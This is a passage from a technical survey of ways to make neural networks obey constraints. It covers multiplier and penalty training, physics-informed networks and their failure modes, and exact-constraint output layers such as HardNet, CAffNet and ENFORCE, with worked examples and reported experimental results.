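3. Raise μ by 2λF. If F is negative, this lowers μ, but for an inequality μ never goes below zero.
4. Repeat until the violation is within the tolerance.

For an inequality, both added terms switch off once the output is well inside the limit. With λ = 9, the example gives:

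| Round | Multiplier μ | Output y | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.396 | 0.8002 | 0.0002 |

Each round divides the violation by 1 + λ, which is 10 here. A penalty alone would need λ = 999 to make the violation as small as it is after the third round.

When training a network, developers usually keep one multiplier for each constraint and measure its violation as an average over many examples. Jergensen warns that if an equation's error is +1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half, the average is zero even though every example violates the equation. Squaring each error before averaging prevents this.

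Jergensen also derived a method that recalculates the multipliers at every training step, which in theory makes the violation decay exponentially. The method requires the gradient of every constraint at every example, and Jergensen judged it unpromising in tests on a simple wave problem.

### What constrained-learning theory guarantees

Chamon and Ribeiro gave this kind of training a theoretical basis in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020). Learning is called probably approximately correct if, given enough random examples, the learned function very probably has close to the lowest possible average error. Chamon and Ribeiro extended this guarantee to functions that must also meet stated requirements, and proved that a learnable problem remains learnable when such requirements are added. The gap between their multiplier-based method's solution and the best one depends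 on the range of functions the network can represent and how hard the constraint is to meet.

*AL-CoLe* (2025) extends the theory to the augmented Lagrangian and proves that enough examples can make the remaining gap as small as desired. The proof assumes that averages over the examples are close to the true averages for every network under consideration. It also assumes strong duality, meaning the right multipliers turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with the same lowest loss. The calculation uses the lowest loss over all possible weights, which ordinary training may not find.

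Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to averages. Suppose a pendulum model must not gain energy on average. If it gains 1 joule on one input in 100 and loses 0.02 joules on each of the others, its average change is about −0.01 joules, so it meets the requirement. Limiting the average of max(0, F), which counts only the gains, is stricter. If that average is at most 0.001 joules, the model can gain 0.1 joules or more on at most 1 percent of inputs. But the theory can't be used to identify those inputs, and it doesn't cover inputs from a different source than the training examples.

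### Using physics in place of labels

A penalty can sometimes replace labels entirely. In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2016) trained a network to find the height of a thrown pillow in video images without height labels. Their dataset contained 602 images from 65 throws. The network estimated the height in each of five consecutive frames. A program then fitted the closest parabola with the curvature that gravity requires, and the loss was the total distance between the estimates and the parabola.

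On new images, the estimates had a correlation of 90.1 percent with heights that Stewart and Ermon had marked by hand. A network trained on marked heights reached 94.5 percent, and random outputs would average 12.1 percent. The physics constraint therefore replaced most of the information in the labels, but not all of it. For example, the parabola does not fix the zero point of the height scale. The equation as printed also omits the factor ½ from the gravity term. A network that satisfied it would report every change in height at twice its true size, which would not affect the correlation.

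Stewart and Ermon then tried to track a walking man by requiring only that his position change at a constant speed. The network always learned to give the same position for every image, which satisfies the constraint with a speed of zero. They had to add a reward for varied outputs and a penalty for positions outside a fixed range. The correlation was then 95.4 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for a network trained on labels, which had overfitted the 11 recorded walks. The score allowed a separate shift and rescaling of the estimates for each walk, so it doesn't show that the network could give absolute positions.

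### Physics-informed neural networks

A physics-informed neural network represents the solution of a differential equation, an equation that relates a quantity to its rates of change. One standard test is the convection equation,

∂u/∂t + β·∂u/∂x = 0,

which describes a pattern u moving along x at speed β without changing shape. The network takes a position x and a time t and returns u. Software calculates both rates of change from the network itself, and the left-hand side of the equation is called the residual. Training minimises the average squared residual at sampled points, plus penalties for starting from the wrong pattern or breaking the conditions at the edges. It needs no measurements of u at later times.

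Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested this on a sine wave travelling at speed β round a loop of length 2π, where the exact solution is sin(x − βt). The networks found this solution at low speeds but failed above β = 10. The relative error, averaged over at least ten runs, was 75 percent at β = 20, 90 percent at β = 30 and 96 percent at β = 40.

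The networks were large enough to represent the solution. Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained the same network at a low speed and then raised β gradually, which reduced the errors at those three speeds to 1.0, 2.0 and 5.3 percent. For an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, they trained on one short stretch of time after another instead of the whole period at once. This reduced the errors from 51–96 percent to 1.2–2.4 percent.

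They traced the failures to the shape of the loss. They shifted the trained weights in the two directions in which the loss curves most sharply and plotted the resulting loss surface. At β = 1 the surface was smooth, but at higher speeds it became rugged, and training appeared to get stuck in a poor minimum. Changing λ did not solve the problem. A larger λ made the surface more rugged, while a smaller one made it smoother but produced solutions that did not satisfy the equation.

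### Disputed causes and tested remedies

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, blame the precision of the arithmetic instead. Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. The standard training algorithm for these problems stops when its progress becomes too small to measure, and at 32 bits this can happen long before it reaches the solution. Xu and colleagues trained 2,000 networks from different random starting weights, and all of them failed on the convection equation. When they continued training a failed network with 64-bit numbers, the loss fell a little further and the error dropped steeply. The loss did not rise along the way, so no loss barrier separated the failed network from a good one.

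Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, offer a third explanation, that the network satisfies the equation at the sampled points and violates it between them. For the convection equation, if the starting pattern and the edges are exactly right, the error at time t is at most t times the largest residual anywhere. A network with a large error must therefore have a large residual somewhere, even if its loss is small. Andersen and Matsubara plotted the residuals of failed networks and found sharp dips at the sampled points. On the wave equation, 64-bit training had succeeded with 10,201 points inside the region but failed with 144.

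Their remedy adds a penalty on the slope of the residual, which discourages narrow dips. On the convection equation at β = 50, its relative error was 0.00054 percent with 800 points, versus 0.72 percent for ordinary 64-bit training with 10,403. Each step takes up to twice as much computation, but training needs fewer points. They also found that overfitting does not explain the failure on the Allen–Cahn equation, which produces sharp boundaries. There, the residual of a 32-bit network was similar at sampled and unsampled points, and higher precision alone fixed the problem.

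He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, compared two of the remedies under matched conditions. They fixed their criterion for success, a relative error below 5 percent, before the main runs. One remedy was 64-bit arithmetic. The other was a network that processes short, overlapping sequences of time points, with an "alignment" penalty when two sequences give different answers for the same point. Each version started from the same five random seeds. The results for convection at β = 50 were:

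| Version | Successes, 32-bit | Median error, 32-bit | Successes, 64-bit | Median error, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0 of 5 | 90% | 1 of 5 | 7.7% |
| Sequence network, no alignment | 0 of 5 | 136% | 0 of 5 | 131% |
| Sequence network, alignment | 2 of 5 | 39% | 3 of 5 | 2.6% |

Higher precision helped the ordinary network much more than its single success suggests, since two of its other errors were below 8 percent and a third was 8.0 percent. But higher precision alone was not enough, contrary to the title of Xu and colleagues' paper, and the error of one network with alignment rose from 5 percent at 32 bits to 129 percent at 64. Alignment was more reliable on a reaction equation, succeeding in all ten runs. With only five seeds per version, small differences in success counts mean little. He and Yuan did not test the slope penalty, so the evidence for its much smaller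 errors comes only from Andersen and Matsubara's own runs.

Developers can check for failures, whatever their cause, by calculating the residual at points left out of training, which requires no labels. Andersen and Matsubara used 10,000 random points and found that, in every failure they observed, the loss at these points stayed high while the training loss fell.

### Why fitting lawful data is not enough

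A network can break a law that all its training examples obey, because a trained network still makes errors and an ordinary loss doesn't favour errors that respect the law. Suppose a weight hangs on a rod 1 metre long and the network misplaces it by 1 centimetre. An error along the weight's circular path, which leaves the predicted rod length almost exactly right, adds as much to the loss as an outward error, which makes the rod 1 centimetre too long.

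Boesen, Haber and Ascher (2022), in *Neural DAEs*, measured this with a chain of five pendulums whose rods were each 1 metre long. The networks predicted the positions of the weights 0.1 seconds ahead. Some had a penalty for wrong rod lengths in their training loss. The table gives the average position error and the violation of the rod lengths on 1,000 test examples, both in centimetres:

| Training examples | No penalty: error | No penalty: violation | Penalty: error | Penalty: violation |
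|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.7 | 10.3 | 17.7 | 7.41 |
| 1,000 | 7.39 | 5.06 | 7.77 | 4.35 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 1.51 | 0.94 |

Without the penalty, the violation fell only as the network became more accurate in general, and it remained between 58 and 75 percent of the position error. The penalty reduced the violation by a further 14 to 28 percent. In simulations of water molecules, the same kind of penalty reduced violations by about 1 percent.

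A penalty can make predictions much worse on unfamiliar inputs. Boesen and colleagues trained networks to remove noise from simulated flow fields in which no fluid appears or disappears, then tested them on fields with ten times as much noise. The penalty reduced the average violation from 167 to 92 but tripled the squared error from 56 to 168. Networks with projection layers, which move each output onto the constraint, had violations below 0.5.

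### Exact satisfaction and satisfaction within a tolerance

A July 2026 preprint, *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, claims that under certain conditions, training will almost never find a network that satisfies an equation exactly at every input. One such equation is the requirement that a network's predicted probabilities add up to 1. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed.

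The proof uses a property of real-analytic functions, a class of smooth functions that includes polynomials, exponentials and tanh. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a negligible set. For example, x² − 1 is zero at just two points. If nothing in the network's design enforces the equation, then for any new input, some of the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly will violate the equation at that input. The size of the violation is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it can be zero for only a negligible share of these settings. Training that starts from random weights will therefore almost surely end at a setting that violates the equation at that input and, by the same property, at almost every other input.

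The theorem requires more adjustable weights than fitting the data requires, training that fits every example perfectly, and a connected set of perfect fits. The last condition is known to fail for some data sets. The theorem excludes networks built from ReLU units, which are very common and have a kink at zero. It also excludes constraints that compare different inputs or involve rates of change, including the differential equations above. The argument doesn't apply to inequalities, because a smooth function can easily stay below a limit over a wide range of inputs. One step of the proof also needs more support. The preprint shows that training avoids the exact solutions after any finite number of steps, but its argument for the limit of endless training relies on a method developed for a different problem, avoiding saddle points.

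For most engineering purposes, the theorem matters less than its name suggests. Few users would care if probabilities added up to 1.0000001, even though that violates the equation. The preprint leaves open whether training can keep violations within a tolerance. In the example with y ≤ 0.8 it clearly can, since λ = 99 is enough for a tolerance of 0.002. Developers can also start the penalty below the limit. With λ = 9 and a penalty that starts at 0.77, y settles at 0.793 and obeys the original constraint. With a network, though, a margin that works on the training examples may be too small on other inputs, and only a proof covering all of S can rule that out.

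### When a soft constraint is the right choice

A soft constraint is a good choice when the law is only approximately true. The bonds in a real water molecule vibrate, so a model that holds them at a fixed length is slightly wrong. If engineers know roughly how far to trust the data and the law, they can calculate λ. Suppose measurements have a standard deviation of σ_d, and the true system departs from the law with a standard deviation of σ_c. If both kinds of error follow a bell curve, the most probable answer minimises the penalised loss with

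λ = σ_d²/σ_c².

With σ_d = 0.1 and σ_c = 0.02, λ is 25. If a measurement is 1 and an approximate law gives 0.8, the best estimate is 0.808. The remaining difference from the law is reasonable because both the measurement and the law are uncertain.

Noisy data can justify a soft constraint even when the law is exact. If an instrument measures a frictionless pendulum's starting speed as 2.1 metres per second when it is really 2.0, the calculated kinetic energy is about 10 percent too high. A model forced to conserve that energy will keep the error for the whole simulation. With a soft constraint, later measurements can correct the error.

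Developers may also have no practical way to enforce the constraint exactly. Krishnapriyan and colleagues note that imposing a differential equation exactly during training is often very difficult, whereas calculating its residual takes a few lines of code. A penalty can help even when exact enforcement is possible. In Boesen and colleagues' pendulum experiments, training with projection alone was unstable because the networks' raw outputs drifted far from the correct rod lengths. Adding a penalty on the raw outputs kept them close enough for the projection to work.

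## Output layers that make violations impossible

An output layer still runs with every prediction after training, unlike a penalty, and a suitable one produces only outputs that satisfy the constraint. The simplest case is a band around a reference function. Constraints are harder to enforce when one limit involves several outputs.

Suppose a network sets the power of two heaters, y₁ and y₂ kilowatts, on a circuit that can supply 4 kilowatts, so y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4. Capping each heater at 2 kilowatts would guarantee this, but would also rule out harmless settings such as 3 and 1. To keep all the allowed settings, designers can use the network's raw numbers to specify a point inside the allowed set, or they can leave the network's output unrestricted and correct it when it breaks the constraint.

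### Describing a position in the allowed set

If neither heater can have negative power, the allowed settings form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Every point of the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The network therefore outputs one number zᵢ per corner, and the layer turns these numbers into weights:

wᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃)).

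Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give the setting (2, 1.2), which uses 3.2 kilowatts. The ConstraintNet architecture works this way. The method suits any polytope (a bounded shape with flat sides) with few corners, but separate lower and upper limits on each of 20 outputs give 2²⁰ corners, more than a million.

Ray-based layers start from an anchor u₀, a point known to lie strictly inside the allowed set, and follow a straight line towards the network's raw output u. If the line leaves the set before reaching u, the layer outputs the point where it crosses the boundary. This avoids listing the set's corners, but the set must be convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

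Write a linear constraint as aᵀy ≤ b, where aᵀy is the sum of the outputs weighted by the numbers in a. The layer then keeps this fraction of the distance from u₀ to u:

α = min(1, (b − aᵀu₀) / (aᵀu − aᵀu₀)).

The formula applies when aᵀy grows along the line. With several constraints, the layer uses the smallest fraction. For the heaters, a = (1, 1) and b = 4. With an anchor of (1, 1) and a raw output of (3, 2), the fraction is (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 2/3, so the layer returns about (2.33, 1.67).

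RAYEN, a ray-based layer, handles linear constraints and several kinds of curved convex sets. But Min and Azizan (2024) point out in *HardNet* that RAYEN may need a new anchor for every prediction when the constraints change with the input.

### Repairing a proposed output

Orthogonal projection moves a forbidden output to the nearest allowed one. For a single linear constraint, the formula follows from two facts. Moving y at right angles to a doesn't change aᵀy, so the shortest repair has to go straight along a. It should also stop as soon as it reaches the limit. Subtracting t·a from y lowers aᵀy by t·‖a‖², where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The violation is aᵀy − b, so t must be (aᵀy − b)/‖a‖². If the output already obeys the constraint, t is zero. Together, this gives

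y' = y − a·max(0, aᵀy − b)/‖a‖².

For a = (1, 1), b = 4 and y = (3, 2), the violation is 1 and ‖a‖² is 2. The layer subtracts 0.5 from each output and returns (2.5, 1.5).

Projection onto a convex set can't move a prediction farther from the true answer if the true answer is in the set. Min and Azizan's proof uses the triangle formed by the raw output, the projected output and the true answer. The angle at the projected output is at least 90 degrees, so the side opposite it, from the raw output to the true answer, is the longest.

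When there are several constraints, correcting a violation of one can break another. If the second heater also needs at least 1.8 kilowatts, its value in the setting (2.5, 1.5) is too low. Raising it to 1.8 brings the total to 4.3, which breaks the first constraint again. In general, finding the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints requires an optimisation solver, which has to run for every prediction and throughout training.

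### HardNet

HardNet replaces the solver with one formula by giving up the demand for the nearest point. Its constraints have the form

lo(x) ≤ A(x)·y ≤ up(x).

Each row of the matrix A(x) defines one weighted sum of the outputs, and lo(x) and up(x) hold the limits on these sums. All three can change with the input x. A row can have only one limit, or two equal limits if the constraint is an equation. The repaired output is

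y' = y + A⁺·[max(0, lo − Ay) − max(0, Ay − up)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

In the heater example, the rows of A are (1, 1) for the total and (0, 1) for the second heater. The calculation for a raw output of (3, 2) is:

1. Compute the weighted sums Ay, which are 5 and 2.
2. Compare them with the limits. The total must fall by 1, and the second heater's power needs no change.
3. Multiply the required changes, (−1, 0), by A⁺. This gives the smallest change in the outputs that has exactly these effects, which is again (−1, 0).
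4. Add the change to the raw output, giving (2, 2).

The formula lowers the total without changing the value that was already acceptable, so one correction can't undo another. The nearest allowed setting, (2.2, 1.8), is about 0.82 from the raw output, while HardNet's is 1 away. The difference can be much larger when two boundaries are almost parallel. With the limits y₂ ≤ 0 and 0.1·y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, HardNet moves an output of (0, 0.1) to (1, 0), about ten times as far as the nearest allowed point, (0, 0).

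HardNet works only if every input has at least one allowed output and the rows of A(x) are independent (no row is a weighted sum of the others). A(x) can therefore have at most as many rows as there are outputs, which allows twice as many limits as outputs if every row has both a lower and an upper limit. Even the heater example can break this rule, because A has three rows for two outputs if each heater has its own lower and upper limit and the circuit limits their total.

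### What the approximation theorem promises

Forcing a network to obey a constraint could make it too rigid to be useful. For example, a layer that always returned (0, 0) would protect the circuit but never heat anything. Ordinary neural networks are universal approximators, which means that a large enough network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet keeps this property for every such function that obeys the constraints, provided that A(x) changes continuously with x.

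They prove that repairing an output multiplies its distance from an allowed target by at most a constant K. The repaired network can therefore reach any desired accuracy if the raw network is K times more accurate than that. K is the largest value of 1 + 2‖A⁺‖·‖A‖ over all inputs, where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. For the two heaters, K is about 6.2, and it grows as boundaries become closer to parallel.

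The theorem rules out one objection to the layer, that it prevents the network from representing useful functions. It doesn't show that training will find a good function or how large the network must be, but an ordinary network of the same kind has the same limitation.

### HardNet's experiments

Min and Azizan first fitted a curve on inputs from −2 to 2, with a different limit on each of four stretches. They compared HardNet with a plain network, a network trained with penalties, and DC3, which repairs outputs by taking a number of small steps down the slope of the violation. Fifty training examples came from the middle of the range, between −1.2 and 1.2. In a second test, the examples covered the whole range. The table gives averages over five runs:

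| Network | Squared error, middle only | Largest violation, middle only | Squared error, whole range | Largest violation, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Penalties | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

HardNet's large advantage in the first test came from limits that contained much of the answer. For example, at x = 2 the true value was −2, and the limit kept the prediction at or below −1.5. When trained on examples from the whole range, HardNet was no more accurate than the other networks, but it was still the only one without violations. In the first test, HardNet took 0.88 milliseconds to predict all 401 test points, compared with 0.14 for the plain network and 6.02 for DC3.

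In another experiment, networks learned to minimise an objective function of 100 variables subject to 50 equations and 50 inequalities, the most constraints HardNet can handle with 100 outputs. A conventional solver reached −14.28 in 1,182 milliseconds. HardNet reached −14.10, about 1 percent worse, in 6.7 milliseconds, and satisfied all the constraints. DC3 also satisfied them but reached only −12.57. The network trained with penalties reached −13.13 but violated every equation slightly. HardNet took 22 minutes to train, compared with about 80 seconds for the plain network and an hour for DC3.

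Min and Azizan also trained a policy to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. With HardNet, the policy met every safety constraint and had an average score of 519, where lower is better. A conventional safety filter, which changes an existing controller's actions as little as possible, also met them but scored 948. The penalty-trained policy scored 480 but broke the constraints.

### More constraints than outputs

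Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove HardNet's limit on the number of linear constraints. Their method uses the fact that the boundary of an allowed set with flat sides consists of faces, edges and corners, and that a few constraints are enough to define each of these. If the raw output breaks a constraint, CAffNet:

1. lists every group of constraints that contains no more constraints than there are outputs;
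2. finds, for each group, a point where the constraints in the group hold with equality;
3. discards points that break any of the other constraints;
4. returns the remaining point nearest to the raw output.

Suppose each heater can use between 0 and 3 kilowatts, the circuit can supply 4 in total, and the network outputs (3.6, 2). Reducing only the first heater to its limit gives (3, 2), which still overloads the circuit. Projecting onto the circuit's limit gives (2.8, 1.2), which is allowed and lies 1.13 from the original output. The corner (3, 1) is also allowed but lies 1.17 away, so CAffNet returns the closer point, (2.8, 1.2). During training, a second network can shift the points along their edges or faces, so that CAffNet can learn a better repair than the nearest point.

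Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one point remains after step 3 whenever the allowed set isn't empty, and that CAffNet is still a universal approximator. The drawback is that the number of groups can be very large. The heaters' five limits give only 15 groups, but 20 constraints on ten outputs give 616,665. A reduced version checks only single constraints and groups of the largest size, which still leaves 184,776 in the second case.

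Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on small optimisation problems with five outputs, three equations and five inequalities, deliberately using more constraints than HardNet allows. HardNet took 1.8 milliseconds to solve 1,000 problems but violated nearly every equation, by up to 0.014. CAffNet satisfied all the constraints and came closer to the best objective value, but took 1,298 milliseconds. The reduced version took 714 milliseconds, and a conventional solver took almost 26 seconds. CAffNet's output can also jump when two candidate points are equally near, which is undesirable in a controller.

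*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante, Chen and Li, 2025) moves the heavy calculation to before deployment. It trains a task network for accuracy and a separate safe network whose outputs satisfy the constraints for every input. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two. Because linear constraints define a convex set, the average satisfies them if the safe output has enough weight. For example, if the task network outputs (3, 2) for the heaters and the safe network outputs (1, 1), weights of two thirds and one third give about (2.33, 1.67).

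This is the point that the ray-based layer found with its anchor at (1, 1). In effect, the safe network supplies a new anchor for every input, which an ordinary ray-based layer does not. The safe network's outputs follow a decision rule, a simple formula that calculates a decision from the input. Robust optimisation, a worst-case method, sets the formula's coefficients so that no input in the stated set leads to a violation. Constante and colleagues use linear formulas, which they acknowledge may be too simple for strongly nonlinear problems. They leave non-convex constraints and a more efficient treatment of equations to future work.

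### Curved constraints

Many physical laws are nonlinear. For example, if a pendulum's rod is 1 metre long, the coordinates y₁ and y₂ of its weight must satisfy y₁² + y₂² = 1. *ENFORCE* (Lastruccio and Schweidtmann, 2025) handles such equations by repeated projection. It replaces the curve near the current output with a straight line with the same slope, projects the output onto the line, and repeats from the new point until the violation is below a chosen tolerance.

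If the network places the pendulum's weight 1.2 metres from the pivot, which is 20 centimetres too far, the first projection reduces the error to 1.7 centimetres, the second to 0.14 millimetres, and the third to about a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre. The projections work best when the first guess is good, because a straight line closely matches the curve only over a short distance.

Lastruccio and Schweidtmann tested ENFORCE on two oscillating outputs linked by a nonlinear equation, with 100 training examples. A plain network explained 99.4 percent of the variation in the outputs, but its largest violation was 17 percent of the largest value of any variable. A network trained with a penalty for violations explained 97.2 percent, with a largest violation of 8 percent. ENFORCE explained 99.9 percent, with a largest violation below 0.0001 percent. It took 8 milliseconds for 1,000 predictions,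 compared with 2 for the plain network. The test had only one equation, and the computation needed for each projection grows with the cube of the number of constraints. Lastruccio and Schweidtmann consider more than about 1,000 constraints computationally demanding.

Projection onto a curve can also make a prediction worse. If the pendulum's weight is at (−1, 0) and the network predicts (0.1, 0), the nearest point on the circle is (1, 0), so projection increases the error from 1.1 to 2 metres. During training, ENFORCE therefore switches its projections on only when they reduce the loss.

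HardNet's formula can also fail when the inequalities are nonlinear. Suppose a robot's hand must stay within 1 metre of its shoulder and no more than 0.8 metres above it, and the network proposes a point 2 metres out and 1.5 metres below the shoulder. Applied to linear approximations of these constraints, the formula leaves the height unchanged because the point already satisfies the height limit. It therefore moves the point only horizontally and never reaches an allowed position, since every allowed position is at most 1 metre below the shoulder.

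Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, solve this by adding a damping term, a positive number ε, to the formula:

next y = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹·r(y).

Here, J contains the slopes of all the constraints at the current output, I is the identity matrix, and r(y) lists the violations. Damping shortens each step and lets the values of satisfied constraints change, so the hand can move up as well as sideways. It also allows the formula to work when the rows of J are not independent.

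Goertzen and colleagues prove that the sum of the squared violations shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step, so enough steps bring the violations within any positive tolerance. The proof assumes that an allowed output exists, that the constraints and violations change smoothly, and that ε is large enough. It also assumes that the violations have a usable slope wherever they are positive, because otherwise the steps could stall at a forbidden point. Damping slows convergence. On the pendulum, ε = 4 is large enough for the theorem and roughly halves the error at each step, so getting below 1 millimetre takes eight steps, compared with two without damping.

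Goertzen and colleagues also tested the method on model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan of future actions. They report that a network could replace the solver with little loss in performance while satisfying the constraints tightly.

### Gradients lost in the repair

All the repair layers described so far can run during training, so the network learns to make the repaired output accurate. When Zhao and colleagues added their layer only after training, a simulated robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. But a repair layer can also block the training signal, as clipping to a band does.

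Orthogonal projection turns the raw heater setting (3, 2) into (2.5, 1.5). If the right answer is (2, 1), small changes to the raw output can only move the repaired output along the line y₁ + y₂ = 4. The repaired output is already the point on this line closest to (2, 1), so the gradient is zero.

Min and Azizan reproduced this failure with HardNet by training on a single example. Training progressed again when they added a second example or took steps ten times as large. They expect the problem to be rare in practice because training averages over many examples. They also suggest starting without the layer and using penalties until most raw outputs satisfy the constraints, as they did for the first 100 rounds of training in their optimisation experiment.

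Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, consider the problem serious enough to need a different layer. An ordinary ray-based layer sends every raw output beyond the boundary on the same ray to the same point. Their layer keeps these outputs apart by multiplying the distance from the anchor by a factor r that is always below 1 and grows with the raw output's distance from the anchor:

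p(u) = u₀ + r·(q(u) − u₀),

where q(u) is the ordinary ray-based result. One of their choices is r = c + (1 − c)·ρ/(ρ + λ), where ρ is the squared distance from u₀ to u, c is between 0 and 1, and λ is positive. With c = 0.1, λ = 1 and the anchor at (1, 1), the raw outputs (3, 2) and (5, 3) become about (2.13, 1.57) and (2.28, 1.64). The ordinary layer sends both to (2.33, 1.67).

Schneider and Kuhn prove that the layer always maps different raw outputs to different results and loses no direction of the gradient wherever the gradient exists. But the results never reach the boundary. If the best setting uses exactly 4 kilowatts, the network can approach it only by making its raw outputs ever larger, which shrinks the gradient along the ray. The layer also changes outputs that were already allowed, so it is unsuitable for repairing a finished network.

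In one of Schneider and Kuhn's tests, a network divided money among 11 assets with at most 25 percent in each. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability. Soft-Radial Projection scored 0.70, RAYEN 0.60, HardNet 0.46 and orthogonal projection 0.44. The two ray-based layers, Soft-Radial Projection and RAYEN, took less than 1 millisecond per run, and the other two took about 6 to 7. HardNet was at a disadvantage because the caps and the requirement to invest everything give the constraint matrix one more row than there are outputs, so Schneider and Kuhn had to add a separate correction. Its score also varied widely over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

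The other test involved sending ride-sharing cars to 150 city zones. Orthogonal projection met 72 percent of demand, while Soft-Radial Projection, RAYEN, HardNet and DC3 all met 84 percent. Lost gradients may explain orthogonal projection's poor result, but RAYEN and HardNet can also lose gradients, and they matched Soft-Radial Projection. How much lost gradients matter therefore seems to depend on the task.

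### Choosing a layer

"Exact" in this table means exact apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

| Method | Constraints | Exact or within a tolerance | Main assumptions | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted corners (ConstraintNet) | Linear, bounded set | Exact | Known corners | Grows with the number of corners |
| Ray to the boundary (RAYEN) | Convex | Exact | Known interior point | Low for fixed constraints |
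| Orthogonal projection | Convex | Exact for one linear constraint; usually within a solver's tolerance for several | Allowed set not empty | One formula, or a solver |
| HardNet | Linear, can change with input | Exact | Independent rows, no more than the outputs | One matrix formula |
| CAffNet | Linear, any number, can change with input | Exact | Allowed set not empty | Up to 2ᵐ − 1 groups for m constraints |
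| Decision rules | Linear, can change with input | Exact | A safe rule exists for all inputs | A second network |
| Soft-Radial Projection | Convex | Exact, strictly inside | Known interior point | Low for fixed linear constraints |
| ENFORCE | Smooth nonlinear equations | Within a tolerance | Fewer equations than outputs; steps converge | Repeated projections |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear equations and inequalities | Within a tolerance | Smoothness, usable slopes, enough damping | Repeated damped steps |

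HardNet is the natural first choice for a few linear constraints because it is exact and fast. CAffNet is worth the extra computation when the constraints outnumber the outputs but both numbers are small. If the allowed set is convex and never changes, a ray-based layer is simpler than either. Nonlinear equations require an iterative method, which satisfies them only to within a tolerance.

### A fluid that obeys thermodynamics

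*Stable and Interpretable Multi-Mode Rheological Universal Differential Equations* (Das, King and colleagues, 2026) uses a projection layer to model polymer liquids, whose resistance to flow depends on how they have been stretched and sheared. In the model, a neural network adds a correction to an established differential equation for the stress in the liquid.

The correction must satisfy the Clausius–Duhem inequality, a form of the second law of thermodynamics. A correction that violated it could let the simulated liquid create mechanical energy as it deforms. At each step of the simulation, the current stress and flow determine which corrections are allowed. These form a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary, like the heater settings with y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4. If the network's correction falls on the wrong side, the layer projects it back into the half-space before the simulation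 continues.

Das and colleagues trained the model on liquids sheared back and forth, using both simulated data and measurements of a silicone polymer. It remained stable and accurate in kinds of flow missing from the training data, such as steady shearing and stretching, where models without the constraint could break down numerically. The team also rescaled the network's inputs and split the network in two, so the projection layer may explain only part of the improvement.

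### How the guarantee can fail

No layer can return an allowed output if none exists. Suppose one sensor sets an output's lower limit to 5 and a faulty one sets its upper limit to 3. If the raw output is 4, HardNet's formula adds 1 for the lower limit, subtracts 1 for the upper limit and returns 4, which breaks both limits without any warning. In CAffNet, no candidate survives, so the software needs a fallback. With decision rules, designers can discover the conflict before the network is in use, because no safe rule exists for an input that has no allowed output.

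An iterative method can also run out of time. If a controller has time for only one projection in the pendulum example, the rod is still 1.7 centimetres too long. In the experiment, ENFORCE's stopping rule used the average violation over a batch of predictions, so a single prediction could have exceeded the tolerance, although none exceeded it by much. Engineers can check each output separately and switch to a safe default if the output fails the check.

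A layer can also hide a badly trained network, because the final output shows no violations even when the raw output is poor. If a faulty network outputs 300 and 200 kilowatts and the only constraint is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4, orthogonal projection returns 52 and −48. These add up to 4, but no heater can produce −48 kilowatts, and 52 on one heater would overload the circuit. Adding limits for each heater would prevent this result, but the network would still be faulty. Zhao and colleagues recommend independent testing and monitoring for safety-critical uses.

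The distance between the raw and repaired outputs is useful to monitor. Lastruccio and Schweidtmann penalise this distance during training, because otherwise the network can learn to produce outputs that are far from the truth but land near it after projection. In their experiment, the penalty halved the number of projections needed in use. After deployment, a growing distance can be a sign that the network is receiving unfamiliar inputs, even if every final output obeys the constraint.

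## Network designs that obey physical laws by construction

An output layer repairs a prediction that breaks a constraint. For some physical laws, designers can avoid this repair by having the network learn a different quantity and calculating the output from it. They choose a calculation whose output obeys the law for any value of the learned quantity, so the law holds for all weights, including the random ones a network has before training.

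### Calculating some outputs from the others

If several outputs must add up to a known total, a network can predict all but one of them, and the software can find the last by subtraction. In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to networks they trained to estimate how clouds move heat and water within each column of a climate model's atmosphere. Climate models need this separate estimate because their columns are too wide to show individual clouds.

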